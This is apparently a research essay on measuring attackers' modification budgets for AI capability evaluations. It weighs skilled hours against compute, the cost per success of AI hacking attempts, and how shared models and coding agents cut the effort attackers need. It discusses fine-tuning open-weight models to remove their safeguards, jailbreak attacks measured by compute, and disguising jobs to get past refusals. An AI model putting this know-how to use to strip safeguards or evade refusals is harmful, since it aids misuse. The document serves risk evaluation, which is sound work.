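Few of these comparisons record what the work cost in labor, and none reports a test of the builders' skill.

| Study | Labor recorded | Skill of the people who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking scaffold | Two weeks, team size not given | Not given |
| Petrov and Volkov | About 500 hours and 17 hours, for two of seven agents | Not measured |
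| METR, 2024 | "A day or two" on the base model; no total | Not given |
| Kwa and colleagues | Two to three engineer-weeks for two models, according to Starace | "Engineer" |
| METR, 2026 | None | Not given |
| *ReCreate*, five scaffolds | None | Not given |

The studies don't report hours or measure skill, so a reader can't tell whether an improvement took a weekend or a year of work. It's also unclear whether a competent engineer could have made the same gain in the same time, or whether it took one of the few people who build such agents for a living. The studies therefore can't be used to fill in a modification budget. They show that reachable capability is often well above a first measurement, which is a reason for caution, but they don't show which attackers can reach it.

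The gaps also make comparisons between models less reliable. Two to three engineer-weeks is about 80 to 120 hours, and the other models in that study got less attention. If one model reaches a score after 100 hours of work and another reaches the same score after 10, the second may well improve more with further work.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides the closest thing to a measured curve of performance against effort. It had Claude Opus 4.7 write scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, at four levels of reasoning effort. The weaker model's accuracy rose from 71.1% at the lowest level to 79.3%, 80.7% and finally 85.6%. The same model wrote every scaffold, a control that is hard to arrange with people, and more effort clearly helped. But the levels are product settings and aren't equal steps, so the small gain between the second and third doesn't establish a plateau. There is also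 no known rate for converting the levels into an engineer's hours.

### An experiment to trace the curve

In its 2024 protocol, METR proposed adjusting a model's score for what "n months of elicitation effort" might add, and called for experiments on how scores grow with effort. Such an experiment could use 24 people, eight from each of three skill levels, such as novices, competent engineers and specialists. The organizers would assign people to levels using a separate screening task. Each person would work alone for 200 active hours, so that time spent coordinating doesn't affect the result. A second round could compare teams of five.

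Everyone would get the same model, in a version that doesn't refuse, because the aim is to measure gains in performance. They would also get the same published tools and the same limits on compute, both for changing the model and for running it on each task. The limits on running matter as much as those on training, because gains from unreported longer runs would otherwise look like gains from skill. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of circuit design, one model's scores with five different harnesses were 16 points apart after two hours of running time but only 6 points apart after six hours.

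Participants would work on practice tasks, and the organizers would keep a separate set of 200 tasks hidden. After every ten active hours, the software would save a copy of each person's model and scaffold. The organizers would score the copies on the hidden tasks only after the experiment, so that nobody could tune their work to the results. A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small changes from one copy to the next would be weak evidence of a real difference.

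The labor would take 4,800 hours, about as much as participants put into Anthropic's two-month bounty program, and would cost $480,000 at $100 an hour. Scoring all 20 copies from each person would cost another $960,000 at about $10 per run, the average AISI paid with its 50-million-token limit. The organizers could instead test six copies from each person for $288,000, then test the copies in between wherever the score jumped.

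*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour contest, held on a university campus, with some of these features. Participants all had the same AI assistant and answered questions about their hacking experience beforehand. However, they were using the assistant to solve challenges, not improving it for others.

The organizers should publish every person's curve as well as the averages, because averaging hides jumps. Suppose eight engineers each make a single 20-point discovery, the first at hour 25, the next at hour 50, and so on up to hour 200. Their average would climb steadily, by 2.5 points every 25 hours. The median in each class would estimate reachable capability at a *p* of one half. The best of eight would give only a rough idea of what one attacker in eight or nine could reach, and estimating what the best one in a hundred could reach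 would take hundreds of participants.

The last step would test the plateaus. When an engineer's score had stopped rising, the organizers would give the same model to two new engineers, one starting from scratch and the other from the first engineer's software and notes. If either soon did better, the first engineer had run out of ideas. If several people who started from scratch stalled at about the same score, the evaluators would have much better grounds for treating it as the limit for that level of skill and compute at that date.

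## How much compute can replace an hour of skilled work?

A curve of score against hours holds compute fixed, but attackers can choose how much skilled work and how much compute to use. Suppose an engineer suspects that poor instructions are limiting a hacking agent's score. She could spend ten hours reading its failed attempts and writing better instructions. Or she could spend one hour setting up a program that generates 200 versions, tests them overnight and keeps the best. The program saves nine hours of skilled work but uses far more compute.

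Besides automated search over prompts and settings, compute can be used for more attempts at a task and longer training, while skill helps in choosing what to try. *MLExpert* (2026) illustrates how much compute a poor choice can waste. In one experiment, a model repeatedly redesigned the scaffold around a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, to improve its results in competition mathematics. Testing each new design meant attempting 30 problems three times each, with up to ten calls to the small model per attempt, or up to 900 calls in total. Someone who could tell in advance that a design was bad would have avoided all of those calls.

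More compute alone improves results a lot on some tasks and very little on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much higher token limits and let them submit answers repeatedly, using the same simple methods on every test. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. All ten models that attempted a set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Within computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending increased success on hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive work.

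Extra attempts help more when there is feedback on whether they succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers raised scores by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. So compute can probably replace more labor in hacking than in biology, where success is harder to recognize.

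### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe this kind of trade with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. A common version assumes that one input can replace the other equally easily whatever the mix:

F(*k*, *h*) = [*γ* × *k*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*) × *h*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*F* is the effective effort that goes into improving the model. Compute, *k*, and skilled hours, *h*, are measured as multiples of their starting levels. The weight *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, the exponents would require dividing by zero, so the formula becomes *k*^*γ* × *h*^(1−*γ*) instead.

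Suppose labor and compute have equal weights and both start at 1, so effort is also 1. If the attacker then loses half of the labor, how much compute would restore effort to 1?

- At an elasticity of 2, the formula requires ½√*k* + ½√0.5 = 1. That makes √*k* about 1.293, so compute must rise to about 1.67 times its original level.
- At an elasticity of 1, it requires √*k* × √0.5 = 1, so compute must double.
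- At an elasticity of 0.5, it requires ½ × (1/*k*) + ½ × (1/0.5) = 1. The labor term already equals 1, so the compute term would have to be zero, and no finite amount of compute is enough.

The differences grow as labor becomes scarcer. The table's last column keeps compute at 1 and gives the attacker 100 times the original labor.

| Elasticity | Compute needed with half the labor | Compute needed with a tenth of the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor and no extra compute |
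|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.84 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | Just under 2 |

Even when labor and compute are complements, each can replace a little of the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, an attacker with 60% of the original labor can make up for the missing 40% by tripling compute.

### What a budget stated only in compute leaves open

A low elasticity helps a rule-maker who limits compute but hurts an evaluator. At an elasticity of 0.5, a team that can't get more compute can't double its effort, however many specialists it hires. At 2, a team with 100 times the labor gets 30 times the effort from the same compute, so the limit barely restrains it.

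An evaluator with plenty of compute and few skilled people benefits from a high elasticity, because automated search can then stand in for a skilled team of attackers. At an elasticity of 2, four times the compute would make up for having no labor. At 1, compute can make up for any loss of labor short of a total one, but a team with a hundredth of the labor needs 100 times the compute. At 0.5, no amount of extra compute can get the evaluator beyond twice the effort that their labor and original compute gave when the two were in balance, but a better-staffed attacker can exceed that limit.

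At any of these elasticities, a compute figure alone is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because it omits the labor that could replace compute or that is needed to make compute of much use. The formula is also only a rough model, since it describes effort, and a test score may stop rising while effort continues to grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubt that anyone knows the function's form even for AI research, which economists have studied more than attacks.

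### Estimates from AI laboratories

If engineers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy more compute per engineer. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the ratio of compute to staff should rise by *σ*%, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used this relationship in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to estimate *σ* for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with data from 2014 to 2024.

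Their answer depends on how they measure compute. Using the raw amount of research compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run near the size of the company's largest models, and estimated −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean compute and labor can't replace each other at all. They used the second measure because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. As the largest models grow, cheaper computing may then add few useful experiments.

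Neither figure is secure. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the line between substitutes and complements, and too close to it to tell which applies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

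Even a precise estimate for laboratories might not apply to attackers. The laboratories were looking for better ways to build new models, while an attacker usually starts with a finished one. For a fine-tuner, a full-scale experiment is one fine-tuning run, which takes very little compute compared with training a leading model. That makes the pessimistic estimate less relevant, though fine-tuning also takes more compute on larger models. The formula was fitted to laboratories that employed hundreds of people and could hire more, so it may not hold for a lone attacker who has never trained a model. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labor as equal in quality, so their estimates can't show whether compute replaces a novice's hour more easily than an expert's.

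Different uses of compute may also have different elasticities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute that runs AI systems as researchers from the compute used for experiments, and suggests that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labor.

### Experts with one chip

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) studied a situation closer to an attacker's. They set eight problems in AI research, such as fine-tuning a model or choosing its training data, and gave each participant up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The participants, 24 human experts and 20 AI models of very different ability, only chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. The best expert's result on each problem served as the standard.

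The weaker participants needed much more compute. The experts matched the final score of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with an estimated 7% of the compute, or just under 3 hours instead of 40. Better choices were therefore worth about 14 times the compute. (The best current model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less compute than the experts.)

But 14 times the compute might not bring a weak participant up to the experts' final score. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the first 30 hours of computing. Older models often stopped finding new approaches and spent the remaining time adjusting the settings of their first working solution. A participant who chooses poorly can replace skill with compute at first, but more compute helps little once they run out of ideas. In the formula, the elasticity would then fall as labor gets scarcer, which the constant-elasticity version rules out.

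The results also depend on how participants could use the compute. A participant whose choices are twice as good reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip, but doubling the number of chips might not help as much because it gives them no extra rounds of learning. All eight problems came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient with compute, although the drop was not statistically significant.

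### Whose labor went into the 36 dollars?

The hacking study by Wei and colleagues seems to show that compute can replace labor almost completely, since eight GPU-hours raised an agent's success rate by more than 40%. They assumed the attacker had no "external assistance", meaning the agent learned only from its own attempts and whether they had worked. They argue that because such methods don't rely on expert knowledge, they could help less sophisticated attackers.

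Wei and colleagues gave the agent a great deal of help, however. They found and removed ten broken exercises, some of which depended on servers that no longer existed. They ran the agent ten times on the remaining exercises to grade their difficulty, so that the practice and test sets would be equally hard. They also removed a tool that let the agent give up, compared two ways of preparing the training data, and listed common programming mistakes for the model to avoid when it redesigned its own scaffold.

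The paper's best method, in which the model revises its instructions after each failed attempt, shows how a good idea can save compute. Eight GPU-hours was enough for 15 attempts at the exercises with this method or about 33 ordinary attempts, and the 15 did better. The model wrote the revisions, but people devised the method and wrote the instructions for carrying it out.

The GPU-hour count is also incomplete. Fine-tuning took 7.1 GPU-hours, of which 1.7 were spent collecting successful attempts, 4.3 on training and 1.1 on the final test. This total excludes a longer training run that the researchers tried for comparison. The longer run made the agent's solutions less varied.

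The study can't be used to estimate an elasticity, because the compute varied but the researchers didn't record or vary their labor. Whitfill and Wu hope to measure the elasticity for AI research with randomized trials, and the same method could work for attacks. Organizers could give some engineers 40 hours and 100 GPU-hours, and others 20 hours and either 100, 200 or 1,000 GPU-hours. If the engineers with 20 hours needed 200 GPU-hours to match the first group, the result would be consistent with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights. If they still fell short with 1,000 GPU-hours, compute would be a poor replacement for labor on that task.

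### Counting operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attacker's effort in computing operations. They tested three kinds of attack on the safeguards of ten models and plotted the attack success rate against the average number of operations used. One summary figure is the number of operations at which half of the attacks succeed.

There are good reasons to measure an attack's compute by counting operations rather than queries or time. Counting queries treats them all as equal, although some attacks need far more computing per query than others. Unlike running time, the number of operations doesn't depend on which chip the attacker uses or how efficiently the software runs. It also puts different kinds of attack on one scale, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert it into energy, time or money. Cryptographers have long rated systems in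 a similar way, by the computing effort needed to break them.

The scale showed differences that success rates had hidden. Within one family of models, the attack that used the most compute needed 20 times as many operations against the largest model as against the smallest, but the attack that used the least needed only 2.8 times as many. Making the model larger therefore did much less to deter an attacker who used the low-compute method.

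Ehghaghi and colleagues note that a count of operations leaves out practical limits such as memory speed, delays, and how much of the work can run in parallel. They also relied on an AI judge that can make mistakes, treated every successful attack as equally harmful, and didn't test attacks tailored to a particular defense.

For a modification budget, the larger omission is the human labor of inventing the three attacks, which the count treats as zero. That labor can easily cost more than the computing. The most compute-hungry attack took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. At the prices Jaffe and Sherburn use, $2.50 for a GPU-hour and $119 for an hour of an expert's time, three minutes of computing costs about 13 cents and three minutes of an expert's time costs about $6. A count of operations works well for comparing the compute needed to repeat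 known attacks, but it is a poor measure of how hard it would be to devise a new one.

### Dollars per success

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes measuring effort in money. Its measure is the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $5 and 1% of attempts succeed, the expected cost per success is $5 / 0.01 = $500. Many criminals could afford that, so a 1% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

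A task that seems easier because a model succeeds at it more often can still have a higher expected cost per success. In one of Irregular's tests, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, for an expected cost of $224 per success. In another, it succeeded in about 4.2% of attempts, but each cost $40.18, so the expected cost was $965.

An expected cost is an average, so some attackers will have to spend more. At $5 an attempt and a 1% success rate, half of attackers would succeed after spending at most $345 each, and 95% after spending at most $1,495 each. A budget in money therefore still needs a stated *p*. Irregular also warns against relying on the measure when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the route.

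Labor affects the cost per success through the harness, which Irregular treats as a cost that varies between attackers. An attacker with good tools may pay less per success than the evaluators did, and one who can't build a comparable harness may pay more. Suppose an engineer could raise the success rate from 1% to 2% by spending 100 hours on a harness, at $119 an hour. The work would cost $11,900 and lower the expected cost per success from $500 to $250, so it would pay for itself after 48 successes. An attacker who needs only one success would spend less by skipping that work and paying for more attempts. How much compute an hour of skilled work is worth therefore depends partly on how many successes the attacker needs.

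If no attempt succeeds, evaluators can't calculate an expected cost. Irregular recommends that they instead report how much they spent before stopping, including on people who helped the model.

### Turning everything into money

Evaluators could extend this approach to the whole budget by multiplying skilled hours by a wage and GPU-hours by a rental price. At the same two prices, a budget of about $10,000 buys either 80 skilled hours and 200 GPU-hours ($10,020) or 10 skilled hours and 3,500 GPU-hours ($9,940).

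An attacker's budget expressed as a single sum of money is easy to compare with what a criminal group might spend or steal. Using one sum also makes economic sense if the attacker can freely buy both compute and skilled work, because they can then choose the best mix for the task. Evaluators could therefore try several mixes that cost $10,000 and report the highest score.

Many attackers can't buy skilled labor freely, though. A group that wants to make a pathogen can't advertise for a virologist. It may find nobody at any price, or it may already have a member with the right training who works for nothing. Illicit labor has no market wage, and anyone who accepts the work may want extra pay for the risk of prison. A government can assign its own staff, whose salaries may be far below what a technology company would pay. An hour of expert work could therefore cost nothing, $119 or far more,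 depending on the attacker.

Even legal labor is difficult to price. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate some wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and they assumed that salary was only 40% of what AI companies paid their staff. If that were true of an expert with a salary of $119 an hour, total pay would be almost $300 an hour, and the same $10,000 would buy 34 hours of work instead of 84.

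Compute prices also vary. Wei and colleagues report just under $36 for eight GPU-hours, or about $4.50 an hour, compared with Jaffe and Sherburn's $2.50. Adjusting an old budget for inflation wouldn't solve the problem, because compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out. If the price of a GPU-hour fell from $2.50 to $1.25, $10,000 would buy 8,000 GPU-hours instead of 4,000, but no more labor than before.

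### When to report hours and compute separately

A sum of money is enough to measure what an attack requires when the attacker needs almost no skilled labor, such as when someone runs published software against many targets and can tell at once which attempts succeeded. It can also be enough when the attacker is a company or criminal business that can hire the people it needs at known wages.

In other cases, evaluators should report hours and compute as a pair, because budgets that cost the same may suit different tasks. Of the two attackers with $10,000 budgets, the one with 3,500 GPU-hours and 10 skilled hours might do better on a code-breaking exercise, where a program can try thousands of ideas and recognize the right one. The one with 80 skilled hours might do better on a task where somebody has to judge each result.

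Reporting skilled hours and GPU-hours separately is also more useful when prices or the supply of labor are uncertain, because readers can apply their own prices to the two figures but can't recover them from a total in dollars. Modifying the model and using the result need separate pairs of figures. Suppose building an agent takes 100 skilled hours and 500 GPU-hours, and each target then takes 1 hour and 2 GPU-hours. A group attacking 1,000 targets would need 1,100 skilled hours and 2,500 GPU-hours, or 1,000 and 2,000 if someone else had published the agent.

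## Why does the same budget reach further as time passes?

Suppose a novice spends ten hours in January 2025 trying to raise an open-weight model's score on a test. In December 2026, another equally skilled novice spends ten hours on the same weights. The second novice will probably get a higher score, because she can start from methods and modified copies of the model that other people have published in the meantime, and AI agents can do some of the skilled work for her.

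### 500 hours once, then one hour each

In this invented example, an expert spends 500 hours modifying a model until it reaches a dangerous score, then puts the new file online with instructions. Each of 1,000 later users needs one hour to download and run it. The expert and the users together work 1,500 hours, or 1.5 hours per user. The work needed for the same capability can therefore be given as 500 hours, one hour or 1.5 hours, depending on the question.

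| Question about risk | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| How hard is it to reach this score before anyone has done it? | 500 hours of an expert's time |
| What does one more attacker need once the file is public? | 1 hour of a novice's time |
| Would the work pay for someone who sells the file to 1,000 customers? | 1.5 hours per customer |

The 500 hours give a developer some idea of how long it has after releasing a model, since one expert working 40 hours a week would finish in twelve and a half weeks. After that, the one-hour figure is the right one for estimating how many people could use the model dangerously. Still reporting 500 hours at that point would overstate the work each of them needs by a factor of 500.

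The average is the least useful of the three for judging an individual attacker, because nobody in the example worked for 1.5 hours. It also treats an expert's hours and novices' hours as equivalent, and it changes with the number of people who use the file. With ten users the average would be 51 hours, and with a million it would be just over one, even though the expert's work and each user's work would be unchanged. Smartcard evaluators avoid the problem by scoring identification and exploitation separately.

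Publication changes only the date, *t*, in the definition of reachable capability. In the earlier invented table, a novice scored 20% after 10 hours and a team of specialists scored 60% after 10,000. If the team publishes its modified model, the novice could score close to 60% after 10 hours, less whatever she loses by not knowing what to ask.

### How methods get out

A description of an expert's method may be enough for others to benefit, even if the expert never publishes a file, and it may spread without the expert's consent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, examines how AI developers could protect their technical know-how. Some of this know-how consists of training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, which are hard to steal. But an insight can also be a prompt format or a tuning trick that someone could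 explain in a few sentences of conversation.

Valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said even the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. They also rated human intelligence (getting secrets out of people) as highly feasible for attackers at all five of RAND's levels, including a lone amateur with $1,000.

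The most important insights here are those that improve a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting techniques. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out because they are relatively cheap and straightforward to apply, so small teams or even individuals could use them to get more out of public models. A stolen tuning trick might greatly help a novice with ten hours, whereas she couldn't use a stolen recipe for training a leading model from scratch because she has neither the chips nor the staff.

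RAND's evidence is mostly the judgment of 20 experts, supported by a literature review. It concerns developers' secrets, not attackers', and gives no rate at which methods leak. The report cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. But that estimate applies to training new models, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers get more out of existing weights.

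### Modified models that anyone can download

Plenty of evidence shows that people share modified models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers have also found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Developers can't recall any of these. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

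The number of files shows that a novice who wants a model without refusals has probably not had to make one for some time, so an evaluator who includes that work in the novice's budget overestimates the effort required. The number is a poor measure of how dangerous the files are, because many may be near-copies of one another, and a model that no longer refuses a request may still answer it badly.

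According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and developers can only hope to make the work laborious. In the example, a better safeguard might raise the time the first user needs from 500 hours to 5,000, which is two and a half years of full-time work for one person. A delay that long is worthwhile, but if someone does the work and publishes the result, the next user still needs only an hour.

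That hour may require expensive hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, warns that a single malicious modification can reach many users. It also notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so it expects the risk from those models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. A shared file removes much more of the need for *h* than of the need for *k*.

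### When sharing doesn't help

Criminals may not want to help their rivals by sharing a method, and an intelligence service that published one would warn its targets. If none of the 1,000 users in the example shared anything, each would have to spend the 500 hours that the expert did, and most novices would never succeed.

However, one person is enough to make a method public, and that person need not be an attacker. Hobbyists and researchers also modify models and like others to see their work. Suppose 50 people have each worked out the same method, and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will publish. It is more reasonable to assume that a method will stay secret if only a handful of people could find it.

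Copied methods may also fail on a new model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this in terms of an insight's transferability (how easily it carries over to other models and tasks) and its shelf life (how long it gives its owner an advantage). Some insights are valuable for weeks and others for years. Adapting the expert's method to next year's model might take the first user of that model 100 hours, which is less than 500 but far more than one.

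Whether a method keeps working depends largely on who controls the weights. The developer of a closed model can block a method once it becomes known, so a novice may get less from the product one month than the month before. An open-weight file never changes, so later attackers can do everything earlier ones could, as long as somebody has kept a copy of the tools. With the same file and budget, what an attacker can achieve on a fixed test should therefore stay the same or rise over time.

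### An agent that can follow a paper

Shared work only helps people who can use it. A scientific paper may describe a method fully enough for an expert to rebuild it and still be useless to a novice. ENISA's definition of an expert includes the ability to build a new attack from a paper. If an AI agent can do this, many more people can use published knowledge.

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title before AISI examined a more sensitive case, biological AI tools. These are specialized AI models that, for example, predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules. Some developers release only part of the information about a tool's method, design and data, to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces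 ReproBAIT, a test built with the biosecurity organization SecureBio to measure whether leading coding agents can re-create published tools from such limited information.

Withholding a tool protects against people who lack the skill to rebuild it. That protection weakens as AI agents acquire the skill, even if the developer never releases anything more. AISI expects agents to get better at rebuilding tools as their research and coding improve. To cause harm with a rebuilt tool, someone must still know what to do with its output and carry out the laboratory work.

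Biosecurity researchers had sorted the risks from AI into two groups. Language models would help novices by making biological knowledge easier to get, and specialized biological models would help experts do more than they could before. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organization GovAI, explains that coding agents connect the two, because someone who can only chat with a language model might use an agent to modify or build a specialized tool.

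A biologist who can't fine-tune a model may gain the most from a coding agent. She already has the domain skill to judge the results, and the agent can supply much of the skill she lacks in modifying models. An engineer who doesn't know biology gains less, because the agent duplicates what he can already do.

### Choosing experiments better than the experts

Besides following papers, an expert has to decide what to try next, which is a large part of modification skill. TasteVal, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn described earlier, measures this separately. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, including the chip and all the AI agents involved, while an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it for the expert's time.

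Among leading models, efficiency with compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the best result within the full budget, however much compute it used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models have therefore mostly improved by reaching a given score with less compute. If the same is true of attacks, attackers with small budgets gain more over time than those with large ones.

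Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model classify 540 of the AI participants' final submissions. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a known part. An attacker who wants to get more out of an existing model can usually rely on known parts too.

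The test's quick, reliable scoring may have made the models look more capable than they are. But the researchers did little to improve the agents' scaffolds, and they spent about a thirtieth as much on each agent run as on each human run. Two of the strongest models, including Opus 5.5, refused to do one of the eight problems. An attacker using a closed model may also be refused, and would then need to disguise the job or use a less capable agent that doesn't refuse.

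### Research tasks finished without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work its researchers give to AI agents. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long each would take a person, so its figures come close to measuring AI labor in hours of skilled human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

| Task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
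|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code to run a finished model. An hour of an agent's work therefore replaces more of a person's time on some kinds of work than on others.

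OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to give agents only suitable tasks, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. That makes the figures a poor measure of progress in the models, but it matters less for estimating what an attacker can do, since attackers can also learn which tasks to delegate. A bigger difference between OpenAI's researchers and attackers is that the researchers could spot a bad result and had the company's own tools and code.

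Anthropic has published a similar measure. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared directly. Anthropic's figure also relies partly on ratings by Claude.

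### Labor that is paid for as compute

An agent works by running a model, so its user pays for its labor as compute, which makes it hard to separate *h* from *k*. In TasteVal, $9,123 would pay for at most 77 hours of an expert's time at $119 an hour. When a model did the same job, it took almost no skilled hours. A limit of ten skilled hours would exclude the expert's run and allow the model's, although the model did at least as well.

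At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour workdays). The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Eight hours of an expert's time at TasteVal's rate would cost $952. OpenAI's researchers are surely paid more than that, but a budget stated only in their hours would still leave out a large part of what went into the work.

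OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth about ten without them. The question was hypothetical, so this is weak evidence, but the respondents use agents every day. Any elasticity of substitution estimated before agents could do this work is probably too low for attackers who have them.

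Compute spent on an agent's thinking can also replace compute spent on experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, but total costs rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Across four settings, though, efficiency rose with the amount of thinking.

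A modification budget can still keep its inputs separate by listing the hours people worked, the compute used to run agents, and the compute used to change and run the model under study. It should also name the agents, because $500 spent on agents in December 2026 buys much better work than it did a year earlier, and readers can't correct for that without knowing which agents were used.

### What a skilled person still adds

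Agents fail often enough that it matters who checks their work. Suppose modifying a model takes five tasks in a row, and an agent completes each one 46% of the time. The chance that all five succeed on the first attempt is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. A novice who can't tell a good result from a bad one has only that 2% chance. An engineer who can recognize a failure and have the agent try again, with up to three attempts per task, gets each task done 84% of the time and all five 42% of the time.

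This assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that misunderstands a task once may well misunderstand it again. The engineer can then explain the task differently or do it herself. Her advantage shrinks for tasks that show whether an attempt succeeded, as hacking exercises do, because the novice can retry them just as easily.

Skilled people also seem better than models at interpreting results. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. OpenAI's researchers likewise criticized their agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI. Of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, they credited people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the newer GPT-6.2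 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily make up for poor judgment. *rTaste* (2026) asked AI agents to propose cheap first experiments based on recent papers, working either as a single researcher or as a team of copies of the same model. On average the teams' proposals were not measurably better, and the agents were weaker at judging their own proposals. The paper also cites METR's assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories, which saw no sign that any of the companies let agents decide spending or research directions. An attacker with a clear target needs less of that judgment than a laboratory does, since the agenda is already set.

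### Is it still a property of the model?

If sharing and AI labor can raise a novice's score while the weights stay the same, the capability she can reach depends on the model, the attacker and the date. Someone could object that this capability is then not a property of the model. The weights don't change when a stranger publishes an attack script, so it seems odd to say that the model has become more capable.

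In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model is capable of something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition seems to support the objection because it includes neither an attacker nor a date.

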